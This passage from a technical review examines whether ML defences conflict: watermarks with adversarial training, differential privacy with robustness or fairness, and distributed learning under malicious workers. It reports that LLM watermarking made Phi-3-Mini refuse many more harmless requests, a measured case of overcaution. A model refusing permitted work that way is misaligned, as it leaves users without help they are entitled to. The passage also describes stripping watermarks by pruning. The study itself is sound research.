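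This repair does not change the robustness guarantee, because the alteration limit for adversarial training stays the same. Its effect on proof of ownership is mixed. A thief who can only query the model can train a copy on its answers. Such copies reproduced 54% and 56% of the new triggers on the two datasets, compared with 6% and 8% of the old ones, and Thakkar and colleagues count anything above 50% as proof. A thief who has the model itself can do more damage by pruning it. Pruning 90% of the parameters cut the new watermark's accuracy on FashionMNIST to about 30%, and the old watermark held up better.

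An ownership test must also avoid flagging models that were not stolen. Namba and Sakuma objected in 2019 that watermarks made from adversarial examples may falsely implicate models that carry no watermark. Thakkar and colleagues reply that the larger alterations distinguish watermarked models from unmarked ones, and their own unmarked models did fail on almost all images altered that much. But they did not test a model that someone else had trained to resist alterations of 0.4, and such a model might give the triggers the expected labels without being stolen. An owner who later needs robustness at 0.4 would have the same difficulty, because the training would then cover the triggers.

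### Private training with certified robustness

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, gave a reason why adversarial training and DP-SGD should be hard to combine. They analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, on data that such a boundary can separate perfectly. If an attacker can alter an input by a distance of up to $c$, the loss at the best parameters $\theta^*$ has a maximum curvature of

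$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{c}{2\|\theta^*\|}.$$

Where curvature is high, a small change in the parameters changes the loss a lot, and the model tends to do worse on new data. Training against larger alterations increases the curvature by raising $c$, and clipping increases it by keeping the parameters small, which lowers $\|\theta^*\|$.

To check this, Hayes and colleagues trained 2,500 logistic-regression models on MNIST with varying alteration sizes and clipping lengths, and another 2,500 with varying alteration sizes and values of $\epsilon$. Curvature rose and accuracy fell as the analysis predicted. They also trained a small neural network on MNIST. It classified 99.03% of ordinary test images correctly with neither defence, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with DP-SGD at $\epsilon=3.8$, and 94.43% with both.

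They do not claim that the combination is impossible, and their mathematics could not prove it. Besides the curvature result, they derive upper bounds on the training loss after a given number of steps. These limit how badly one training method can do, but proving impossibility would require a limit on how well any method can do. They also stress that the bounds are not tight.

A year later, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, combined differential privacy with a different form of robustness. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues from 2019 guarantees that the answer stays the same under any alteration whose Euclidean length is less than

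$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, apart from a small chance of error because the classifier has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least a stated size.

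For large radii the model has to classify noisy images well, so it should train on them. This creates a privacy problem because every noisy copy of a record carries information about that record. Wu and colleagues solve it by averaging the gradients of a record and its $K$ copies before clipping:

$$\text{clip}_C\Big(\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i^j,y_i)\Big).$$

The record contributes one vector of length at most $C$ no matter how many copies there are, so the calculation of $\epsilon$ doesn't change. Adding noise to inputs after training doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee either, because it makes no further use of the training data.

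The next table compares certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, with $\sigma=0.25$. Both private methods have $\epsilon=3$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The last column gives results for a variant that trains on adversarially altered copies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.6% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 44.3% |

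Accuracy on unaltered images was less than two points lower than with DP-SGD, for example 87.89% instead of 89.74% on CIFAR-10. Copies with plain Gaussian noise worked almost as well and took less computation to produce.

This repair fully preserves the privacy guarantee, but it is less clear how much of a conflict the repair removed. The DP-SGD models in the middle column had no robustness training, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which had neither privacy nor robustness training, reached only 9.5%. Much of the gain must therefore come from adding robustness training at all. Measuring how much privacy lowers performance would require comparing the last column with a non-private model trained on similar copies, which the table does not include.

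The robustness guarantee also differs from the one Hayes and colleagues pursued. On MNIST, they trained against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. With 784 pixels, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 8.4, far beyond a radius of 0.25. The utility figures also need caution because Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images without the noise and voting, whereas the certificate applies only to the classifier that uses them. Their CIFAR-10 model was also pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of public images that $\epsilon$ does not cover.

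They did show that a method can combine $\epsilon=3$ with a certificate at radius 0.25 for about three quarters of FashionMNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was up to 2.5 times that of the best earlier private method, so that method's results were a poor guide to what was possible.

### Choosing among watermarked answers

Watermarks for language models let someone with a secret key recognise the generated text. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) studied how two watermarking schemes affect truthfulness and safety. The KGW scheme uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) at each step and makes green tokens more likely. A detector then counts the green tokens. The Gumbel scheme selects tokens with pseudorandom numbers derived from the key. It is distortion-free, meaning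 that its answers, averaged over all keys, have the same distribution as those of the unmarked model.

The division into green and red ignores meaning, so it can push a model towards answering a dangerous request or refusing a harmless one. Unsafe answers from Qwen2-7B rose by 1.2% under KGW and 3.9% under Gumbel. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, mainly because it refused more requests of every kind. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel.

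The repair does not change KGW. The model generates two to four watermarked answers to each request, a separate reward model scores them for qualities such as safety and helpfulness, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With four candidates, every model tested was at least as truthful as its unwatermarked version, and unsafe answers became less common. Detection was barely affected. With two candidates, the share of watermarked texts that the KGW detector missed fell from 6.5% to 6.4% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and rose from 6.1% to 7.6% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest increase in the comparison.

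With the Gumbel scheme, the repair sacrifices distortion-freeness, the guarantee that watermarking leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. For a fixed key, the scheme always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so Verma and colleagues added random sampling to obtain different candidates to choose from. The added sampling removes the guarantee, although the watermark is still detectable.

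Another difficulty lies in the comparison itself. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the watermark lowers the average reward. Assuming that rewards follow a normal distribution, Verma and colleagues prove that the best of $n$ watermarked answers satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward, best of } n \text{ watermarked}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{reward, one unmarked}]\ \ge\ C\sqrt{\log n}-\Delta,$$

where $C$ is here a positive constant that depends on the spread of the rewards. Choosing the better of two answers raises the expected reward by about 0.56 standard deviations, which can more than offset the damage. But the unmarked model would gain just as much from the same selection. If the watermark shifts the average without changing the spread, as they assume, then the best of $n$ unmarked answers stays ahead by exactly $\Delta$ for every $n$. The repair therefore compensates for the loss without removing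 it. This is enough for a developer who wants answers as good as the original model's and can pay for extra ones. A developer who already selects the best of several answers would still see the full loss.

### What a series of repairs can show

A repair refutes a claim of fundamental incompatibility only if it meets every condition in that claim, so success on MNIST alone cannot refute a claim about a wider set of tasks. Repairs involving robustness or ownership are also uncertain because most experiments measure performance under known attacks, and a stronger attack could undo an apparent success.

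Repairing some conflicts doesn't show that all of them can be repaired. Successful repairs are probably easier to publish than failed ones, so the literature may overstate how often redesign works. Szyller and Asokan do report their failures, and separating the optimisers resolved only one of their three conflicts, on two of three datasets. Duddu and colleagues add that methods built on a modified training objective often trade protection against utility. Such methods are also specific to the defences being combined and hard to extend to a third. For example, a watermark that works with adversarial training and a private training method that works with certified robustness don't by themselves give a model that is watermarked, robust and private.

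Sometimes a repair succeeds by giving up an original aim. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, address the conflict between tracing generated text and protecting the people who use it. Some users paraphrase their text to escape detection, which weakens the watermark for everyone else's purposes too. Han and Hashimoto limit how much any one text can reveal. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the unmarked model produces text $y$, their watermark guarantees for every key $k$ that

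$$e^{-\epsilon}p(y)\ \le\ \Pr[\text{marked model produces } y\mid k]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}p(y).$$

The watermarking scheme satisfies a local form of differential privacy, which protects each released text, not the training records. It uses the key to colour whole answers green or red. The model returns a green answer immediately, but returns a red one only with probability $e^{-\epsilon}$ and otherwise tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. At $\epsilon=1$, with the colours equally likely, about 73% of marked texts are green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones. The colour of a single text is weak evidence of where it came from, but the share of green texts in a large collection shows roughly how many came from the model.

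In a test with 2,000 web texts at $\epsilon=1$, the mean squared error of the estimated share was 0.0019, or a typical error of about four percentage points. With only 100 essays on a single prompt and a weaker $\epsilon$ of 2, the typical error was about 11 points. This accuracy may be enough for a regulator who wants to know how common generated text is.

Han and Hashimoto reconcile privacy with measuring overall use, but their method won't help a teacher who wants to know whether one particular essay is generated. Adding up the right-hand inequality over all the texts that a detector flags shows that the detector can catch marked texts at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as often as it wrongly flags unmarked texts from the same model. At $\epsilon=1$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches at most 2.7% of marked texts. This limit follows from the privacy guarantee itself, so a better sampler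 or detector can't raise it. Reliable detection of individual texts therefore remains incompatible with the guarantee at small $\epsilon$.

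## The view that some guarantees exclude each other

Researchers have also looked for unavoidable limits, like the one on detecting individual texts, in other pairs of guarantees. They hold that at least some conflicts follow from the guarantees themselves and can be proved without training a model. The best-developed results concern differential privacy combined with either group fairness or protection against malicious participants in joint training. Both show that incompatibility is provable, but how much the proofs rule out depends on easily overlooked details of the guarantees.

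### Privacy with guaranteed fairness

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) asked whether a private classifier can have the same false-positive and false-negative rates in different groups. They concluded that privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal rates, even if the algorithm has access to the whole population instead of a sample. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) restates their theorem in terms of equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. In this version, no classifier that satisfies both $(\epsilon,0)$-differential privacy and equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label.

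The original proof by Cummings and colleagues seems to contain an error. It starts with a classifier that is fair on one population and constructs a neighbouring population on which the classifier is supposed to be unfair, with true-positive rates of $\tfrac14-\tau$ and $\tfrac14+\tau$ in the two groups. Agarwal recalculates these rates in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* and finds that both equal 1, so the classifier is fair on the second population too. Agarwal still believes the theorem and proves a stronger version in a different way, building on Agarwal's 2020 thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*.

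The stronger theorem shows that an algorithm can output only constant classifiers if it satisfies $(\epsilon,0)$-differential privacy for some finite $\epsilon$ and always outputs an approximately fair classifier, whatever the data.

1. Suppose the algorithm $A$ outputs a classifier $h$ with positive probability on a dataset $D$. For any neighbouring dataset $D'$, privacy requires $\Pr[A(D)=h]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(D')=h]$. If the probability on $D'$ were zero, the probability on $D$ would be zero too. So $A$ can also output $h$ on $D'$. Changing one record at a time leads from $D$ to any other dataset of the same size, so $A$ can output $h$ on all of them.
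2. Since $A$ never outputs an unfair classifier, $h$ must be fair on every dataset.
3. If $h$ is not constant, there is a dataset on which it is unfair.

For the third step, suppose a bank uses $h$ to decide on loans. If $h$ is not constant, some person in group 0 gets a different decision from some person in group 1. (If two people in the same group get different decisions, anyone in the other group differs from one of them.) Say $h$ rejects people with features $x_1$ in group 0 and accepts people with features $x_2$ in group 1. Agarwal constructs the following population, where $\tau$ is a small positive number.

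| Group | Features | Would repay | Share of population | Decision by $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | Yes | $\tfrac12-\tau$ | Reject |
| 0 | $x_1$ | No | $\tau$ | Reject |
| 1 | $x_2$ | No | $\tfrac12-\tau$ | Accept |
| 1 | $x_2$ | Yes | $\tau$ | Accept |

Among people who would repay, $h$ accepts nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1. The gap between the true-positive rates is 100 percentage points, so $h$ would violate the fairness requirement even if it allowed a gap of 50 points. The same construction violates equalised odds and other common definitions of group fairness.

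Agarwal states the theorem for whole populations, counting two populations as neighbours if their distributions are close enough, and says that it also holds for finite training sets. A constant classifier can still have high accuracy. If nine in ten loan applicants repay, approving every application is right 90% of the time, but it uses no information about individual applicants.

### How much of the theorem survives relaxation

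The first step of the proof shows only that a probability is positive, and the probability may be extremely small. If it takes $k$ changed records to turn $D$ into a dataset $D'$ on which $h$ is unfair, applying the privacy inequality $k$ times gives

$$\Pr[A(D')=h]\ \ge\ e^{-k\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D)=h].$$

For exact fairness, $k$ is generally 1, because a single record can break an exact equality between two rates. At $\epsilon=1$, an algorithm that is almost certain to output $h$ on $D$ must then output $h$ with a probability of at least about 37% on $D'$, where $h$ is unfair. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally would therefore not avoid the conflict with exact fairness.

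With approximate fairness, however, the bound falls to about $2\times10^{-22}$ if 50 records have to change before $h$ exceeds the permitted gap. Agarwal's theorem still applies, because it forbids any unfair output, but nobody would notice a failure that rare.

The exponential mechanism can achieve approximate fairness with $\delta=0$ if such rare failures are acceptable. It chooses from a fixed list of $N$ classifiers, each with probability proportional to $e^{-\epsilon s/2}$, where $s$ is the smallest number of records that would have to change for that classifier to meet stated fairness and accuracy requirements on the dataset. Changing one record changes each $s$ by at most 1, so the choice satisfies $(\epsilon,0)$-differential privacy. If at least one classifier on the list meets the requirements, the chance of choosing one that is $t$ or more records away from meeting them is at most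 $Ne^{-\epsilon t/2}$. With 1,000 classifiers, $\epsilon=1$ and $t=50$, that is about one in 70 million. Being fewer than 50 records away from the requirements is a minor violation if every group has many thousands of records.

Permitting a positive $\delta$ also helps because a classifier with probability at most $\delta$ on one dataset may have probability zero on the next, so the chain in the first step can break. At $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the privacy inequalities allow the probability of $h$ to fall from 1 to 0 over about two dozen changed records. An algorithm can therefore output $h$ on datasets where $h$ is comfortably fair and switch to a constant classifier before $h$ becomes unfair, so that it never outputs an unfair classifier but is not always trivial.

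The published positive results fit this analysis. Cummings and colleagues show that a private learner can, with high probability, be both approximately fair and accurate, and give an efficient algorithm. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that provide both differential privacy and equalised odds. The algorithms use $\delta>0$, as DP-SGD does. Agarwal acknowledges that one could also call an algorithm fair if it outputs a fair classifier with high probability, and leaves that case for future work.

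*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that exact equal opportunity forces trivial accuracy on certain distributions, even without a privacy requirement. A private and fair algorithm would also have trivial accuracy on those distributions, and removing the privacy guarantee would not improve it.

A measurable tension can remain after these relaxations. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) study how the trade-off depends on the size and frequency of subpopulations, and find that giving up some overall accuracy can lead to good fairness even under strict privacy. A developer might accept that exchange, but calling privacy and fairness incompatible would hide it.

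Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, consider the earlier impossibility results unrealistic and ask how much fairness a model loses when its training becomes private. Let $F_k(h)$ measure how well classifier $h$ treats group $k$ compared with the whole population. They prove that for any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$,

$$|F_k(h)-F_k(h')|\ \le\ \chi_k(h)\,\|h-h'\|,$$

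where $\|h-h'\|$ is the distance between the models and $\chi_k(h)$ is small if $h$ is confident about most people. The reasoning is that a small change in the model can reverse a decision only if the scores of the two leading labels were close. If few such cases exist in a group, the group's error rates can't change much.

Mangold and colleagues combine this with a bound on the distance between the private model and the best non-private one. The resulting bound on the difference in fairness is proportional to $\sqrt{p}/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training records. It applies to strongly convex training objectives, such as logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters, but not to those of ordinary deep networks. The guarantee limits only the difference in fairness between the two models, so if the best non-private model is unfair,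 the private one may be just as unfair.

These results do not contradict Agarwal's theorem, which requires fairness on every possible population, including one in which nearly everyone the classifier rejects would have repaid. Mangold and colleagues compare two models on a single population with enough data.

*Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) shows that an impossibility theorem can also allow for occasional failures. The paper considers where to place a public facility on a street of length $m$, given the residents' locations. If the number of residents is odd, with just over half at the left end and the rest at the right end, moving one resident from left to right reverses the majority. The paper's measure of unfairness is at least $m/2$ whenever the facility is at the midpoint or on the minority's side.

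Let $a$ be the probability of that outcome on the original dataset and $b$ the probability after one resident has moved. With $\delta=0$, privacy gives $b\ge e^{-\epsilon}(1-a)$, so $a$ and $b$ cannot both be small. On one of the two datasets, the probability of an unfair location is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\epsilon}},$$

which is about 27% at $\epsilon=1$ and 5% at $\epsilon=3$. Here a positive $\delta$ hardly helps, since it only changes the numerator to $1-\delta$. But the dataset is a near tie. If it took ten moves to reverse the majority, the same argument would give only $1/(1+e^{10\epsilon})$, or less than one in 20,000 at $\epsilon=1$.

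Whether privacy conflicts with fairness also depends on the definition of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, much as differential privacy requires similar output distributions for similar datasets. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports that, with suitable measures of similarity, differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness. A theorem about equal opportunity therefore does not show that privacy conflicts with fairness in general.

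### Privacy among malicious participants

In distributed learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. Each participant, or worker, computes a gradient on its own data, and a central server combines the gradients. The server's operator may try to reconstruct patients' records from the gradients, and malicious workers may send false gradients to ruin the model. Each worker can protect privacy by adding noise to its gradient before sending it. To limit sabotage, the server can replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, which discounts gradients that differ sharply from the rest.

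Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, found that these standard methods work badly together. A robust rule relies on honest gradients resembling one another, and privacy noise makes them differ. The usual test for whether a rule will work requires

$$\frac{\sqrt{V+8d\,\dfrac{G_{\max}^2}{\epsilon^2b^2}\log\dfrac{1.25}{\delta}}}{\|\nabla Q\|}\ \le\ k.$$

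Here $V$ is the natural variance of the honest gradients, $d$ the number of model parameters, $G_{\max}$ the largest permitted gradient length, $b$ the number of records in a worker's batch and $\nabla Q$ the true gradient. The constant $k$ depends on the aggregation rule and the share of malicious workers. The second term under the root comes from the privacy noise, which acts on all $d$ parameters. For a fixed share of malicious workers, $b$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that each batch would need more than 5,000 records.

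They also trained a small 69-parameter classifier of phishing websites using 11 workers, five of them malicious. A batch of 10 records was enough for training to succeed without noise or attacks, and a batch of 50 was enough with only one of the two. Training with both succeeded at a batch size of 500. They describe the incompatibility as an antagonism that may be hard to resolve in practice, and say it is not strictly an impossibility.

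The theory doesn't establish an impossibility either, because the test is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still resist attack. Two years later, four of the five authors contributed to a sharper analysis, *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023). It objects that the earlier argument depended on an overly restrictive definition of resilience. It instead defines robustness by the final model's loss on the honest workers' data, which must come within an error $\varrho$ of the lowest possible, even though the server doesn't know which workers are honest. For privacy, it requires $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for everything that passes between the server and each honest worker.

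With these definitions, they prove a lower bound for every distributed algorithm, whatever noise or aggregation rule it uses. The task is to estimate an average, with squared distance as the loss. With $n$ workers, of whom up to $f$ are malicious, and $m$ records per worker,

$$\varrho=\widetilde{\Omega}\Big(\underbrace{\frac{d}{\epsilon^2nm^2}}_{\text{privacy}}+\underbrace{\frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\epsilon^2m^2}}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\frac fn\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}}\Big).$$

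The symbol $\widetilde\Omega$ means "at least this much, up to constant and logarithmic factors". $G$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ. The privacy and robustness terms are what each guarantee adds to the bound on its own, and the interaction term is the extra amount added by having both.

Suppose 20 hospitals hold 10,000 records each, and four of the hospitals may be malicious. The theorem requires $\epsilon\le 1/(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)})$, which is 0.013 here, so let $\epsilon=0.01$. A $\delta$ of $10^{-7}$ also meets its conditions. With $G=1$, the terms have these sizes.

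| Term | Estimating one number ($d=1$) | Estimating 100 numbers ($d=100$) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| Interaction | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bound omits constant factors, so the figures are useful only for rough comparison. The interaction term is always $f/d$ times the privacy term, which makes it four times as large for a single average but only 4% as large for 100 averages. The robustness term dominates in both columns because a malicious hospital can pass for an honest one with unusual patients. More records would not reduce that term, but doubling $m$ would cut the other two to a quarter.

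The interaction term does not grow with the size of the model, although the conflict that Guerraoui and colleagues found did. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from the methods. Allouah and colleagues note that older rules based on medians have an upper bound with an extra factor of $d$ in the interaction term. For the 100 averages in the example, that factor would raise the term from 0.00002 to 0.002, four times the privacy term.

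To prove the interaction term, Allouah and colleagues turn any private and robust distributed algorithm into an ordinary private algorithm for averaging one dataset.

1. Give the dataset to one worker. Fill the datasets of $f$ other workers with the value $-1$ and those of the remaining $n-f-1$ workers with $+1$.
2. Run the distributed algorithm. It can't tell which $f$ workers are malicious, so its answer has to be accurate for every possible group of $n-f$ honest workers.
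3. This requirement forces the answer to reveal the average of the chosen dataset, with an error of at most about $\frac{n-f}{f+1}\varrho$.
4. An earlier theorem by Steinke and Ullman gives a minimum error for any private estimate of such an average, proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/(\epsilon^2m^2)$. Hence $\varrho$ must be at least about $\frac{f+1}{n-f}$ times that amount.

This part of the proof works for any $\epsilon$ below 1, and only the privacy term needs the limit of 0.01. That limit is a serious restriction, since experiments commonly use a value of 3. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof could remove it, though the bound would be slightly weaker.

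They also give an algorithm that nearly reaches the lower bound. Each worker clips its gradients, adds noise, and sends a running average of its noisy gradients, which smooths out some of the noise. The server examines every possible group of $n-f$ workers, selects the group whose messages vary least in their direction of greatest variation, and averages that group's messages. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the algorithm's error matches the lower bound up to a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$ in the privacy term, which shows that the unavoidable error is not much larger than the bound.

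The algorithm requires a lot of computation because it examines many groups of workers at every step. There are 4,845 groups with 20 workers, four of them possibly malicious, and more than $10^{20}$ with 100 workers, 20 of them possibly malicious. Allouah and colleagues leave the search for a more efficient version to future work.

The theorem sets a lower bound on the error of every algorithm of this kind, not just the particular methods that had failed. Whether the guarantees are incompatible in practice depends on the largest error the participants can accept. If they need an error below the bound, no such algorithm can achieve it, but with enough records the interaction term may be negligible.

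### When robustness produces privacy

Allouah and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn private data. If the server is trusted and only the published result has to be private, privacy and robustness can support each other. The server can inspect the original records, discount suspicious ones, and then randomise the result once.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) proves the claim in its title for a range of problems that involve estimating a distribution's parameters from samples. Robustness here means that the estimate stays accurate after an adversary replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the samples. This differs from resistance to adversarial examples, where the attacker alters an input to a trained model.

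Their method uses the exponential mechanism to convert a robust estimator into a private one. For each candidate answer $\theta$, let $s(\theta)$ be the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return an answer close to $\theta$. The private algorithm selects $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\epsilon s(\theta)/2}$. It is private because changing one person's record changes every $s(\theta)$ by at most 1. It is accurate because changing a few records cannot move a robust estimator far from the truth, so every distant candidate has a high $s(\theta)$ and a tiny weight. A high-dimensional space contains many distant candidates, so the dataset has to be large enough to keep their combined weight small.

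For estimating the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution with known, equal spread in all directions, Hopkins and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that satisfies $(\epsilon,0)$-differential privacy. Its error is at most $\alpha$, plus an amount roughly proportional to $\eta$, if the number of samples is about

$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d}{\alpha\epsilon}+\frac{d\log R}{\epsilon},$$

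where $R$ is a known limit on the length of the mean. This version leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the terms for the failure probability. With $d=100$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $R=100$, the terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 460. The estimate would need the 10,000 without any privacy, so privacy adds roughly 15%. At $\epsilon=0.1$, privacy adds about 14,600 and more than doubles the total. The same algorithm also tolerates a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted samples, so one method delivers both guarantees at a known price.

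A partial converse, which Hopkins and colleagues credit to earlier work by Georgiev and Hopkins, is that a private algorithm that almost never fails is automatically robust. The argument uses the same chain of datasets as Agarwal's proof. If an algorithm fails with probability $\beta$ on clean data and an adversary changes $k$ records, it fails with probability at most $e^{k\epsilon}\beta$ on the corrupted data. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\beta=10^{-50}$, this probability stays below one in three million even with 100 corrupted records. Privacy and robustness are compatible in this case because the chain limits how fast a small probability of failure can grow, whereas in Agarwal's theorem it creates a conflict by carrying a small probability of an unfair output to every dataset.

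*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) shows that privacy and robustness to corrupted data are equivalent for low-dimensional problems, according to the survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024).

The equivalence does not extend to every estimator or task. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone is not enough for privacy. Privacy must hold for every dataset, whereas robustness usually holds only when the honest data follow a suitable distribution. A private estimate must also be insensitive to changes in ordinary records, not just to outliers. Hopkins and colleagues also discuss cases where their conversion of an optimal robust estimator does not yield an optimal private one.

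A close connection between two guarantees can also lead to impossibility results. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the conversion from robustness to privacy to construct private algorithms, and the reverse conversion to prove limits on what private algorithms can compute efficiently. If an efficient private algorithm would yield an efficient robust one, then evidence that efficient robust estimation is impossible is also evidence against efficient private estimation. The two guarantees are then compatible in principle, but both may take too much computing time to achieve.

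## What a failed tuning search shows

Most pairs of defences have no theorem like Agarwal's or lower bound like the one by Allouah and colleagues. The evidence that they conflict usually comes from a failed tuning search, in which experimenters vary the hyperparameters (values chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and find no setting at which both defences work. A failed search can't prove that the defences conflict at every setting, because some settings always remain untested. How strongly it suggests a conflict depends on how the experimenters chose the settings and how reliably they would have recognised a success.

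### What the searches covered

Szyller and Asokan ran a tuning search for each of their three conflicts. For adversarial training with a watermark, they varied the limit on the size of the alterations and the number of trigger images. Only the smallest limit ended the conflict on FashionMNIST, and it made the protection much weaker. No limit ended the conflict on CIFAR-10. Cutting the trigger set from 100 images to 25 lowered watermark accuracy and improved robust accuracy, but not by enough to end the conflict on either dataset.

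For DP-SGD with a watermark, watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all three values of $\epsilon$ tested. Adding triggers helped more than increasing $\epsilon$, but the two defences still conflicted on all three datasets. For adversarial training with radioactive data, the loss difference stayed near zero and ordinary accuracy fell as the share of marked images rose from 10% to 20% and then 35%.

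Testing a few values of each hyperparameter can't establish their conclusion that there is "no sweet spot". For example, they object that reducing the trigger set to 25 on CIFAR-10 raises the probability of a false match from about $10^{-92}$ to $10^{-18}$, but both probabilities are negligible. Even with 10 triggers, the probability of 8 matching by chance would be below four in ten million. Robust accuracy might have recovered further with fewer than 25 triggers, and the owner would still have had good evidence of ownership.

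Duddu and colleagues first tested every pair of defences with hyperparameters that suited each defence alone. They then ran a grid search on the eight conflicting pairs, trying every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. The counts below leave out the pruning threshold, for which they tried values from 0.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05.

| Pair, in order of application | Hyperparameters varied | Settings per dataset | Conflict after tuning |
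|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset watermark, fine-tuning | Patch size, share of data marked | 6 | Yes |
| Dataset watermark, pruning | Patch size, share of data marked, pruning threshold | 6 | Only on UTKFace |
| Backdoor watermark, fine-tuning | Patch size, share of data marked | 6 | Yes |
| Backdoor watermark, pruning | Patch size, share of data marked, pruning threshold | 6 | Yes |
| Watermark in the training objective, pruning | Share of data marked, training noise, noise step size, pruning threshold | 36 | Yes |
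| Fairness penalty, dataset inference | Penalty weight, iterations, number of fingerprints | 36 or 48 | Yes |
| Adversarial training, pruning | Weight on robustness, pruning threshold | 4 | Yes |
| Dataset watermark, watermark in the model's answers | Patch size, share of data marked, share of answers marked | 18 | No |

For the fairness penalty with dataset inference, the paper reports 36 experiments but calculates the number as 4 × 4 × 3, which is 48. Either the total is wrong or the grid was smaller than the one listed.

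Tuning fully resolved one of the eight conflicts, between the two watermarks, and only one of the 18 settings worked. Tuning also resolved the conflict between the dataset watermark and pruning on FashionMNIST, but the paper still counts that pair as conflicting because tuning failed on UTKFace. The other six pairs stayed in conflict.

### Four explanations for the same failure

Duddu and colleagues list four factors that can make tuning fail.

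- **No hyperparameter affects the cause.** They suggest this for four of the five pairs that combine a watermark with backdoor removal. Changing the size of the patch doesn't stop the watermark from being a backdoor.
- **The search space is too narrow.** A working setting may lie outside the values tried. They suggest this for the fairness penalty with dataset inference and for adversarial training with pruning.
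- **The optimisation landscape is difficult.** If the loss has many local minima, tuning may stop at a poor solution although a better one exists. They recommend trying random search or Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting.
- **The defences are fundamentally incompatible.** No setting works because none can.

A failed search is expected in all four cases, but experimenters can check for further signs of the first three. If no hyperparameter affects the cause, results should stay flat as each one changes. If the space is too narrow, results may still be improving at its edge. If training gets stuck in poor solutions, repeated runs from different starting points may give very different results. The remedy then is to change the training, since choosing hyperparameters better won't help a run that gets stuck even at a good setting.

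These checks can support an ordinary explanation, but they can't establish fundamental incompatibility by elimination, because the missing hyperparameter may be one nobody has thought of. For example, using a separate optimiser made the watermark work under DP-SGD, but no setting in the original search included one.

Tuning resolved one pair on one dataset, which casts some doubt on the explanation for the other four watermark pairs. On FashionMNIST, a smaller patch and a larger share of marked data seemed to help the dataset watermark survive pruning, so these hyperparameters may affect the conflict. They did not help with fine-tuning. Some of these pairs may fail because of how success is defined, if the watermark and the attacker's backdoor are the same patch.

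### What the number of failures implies

Suppose that experimenters draw $n$ settings independently and at random from a stated space, and that a share $q$ of the space works. The probability that every draw fails is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

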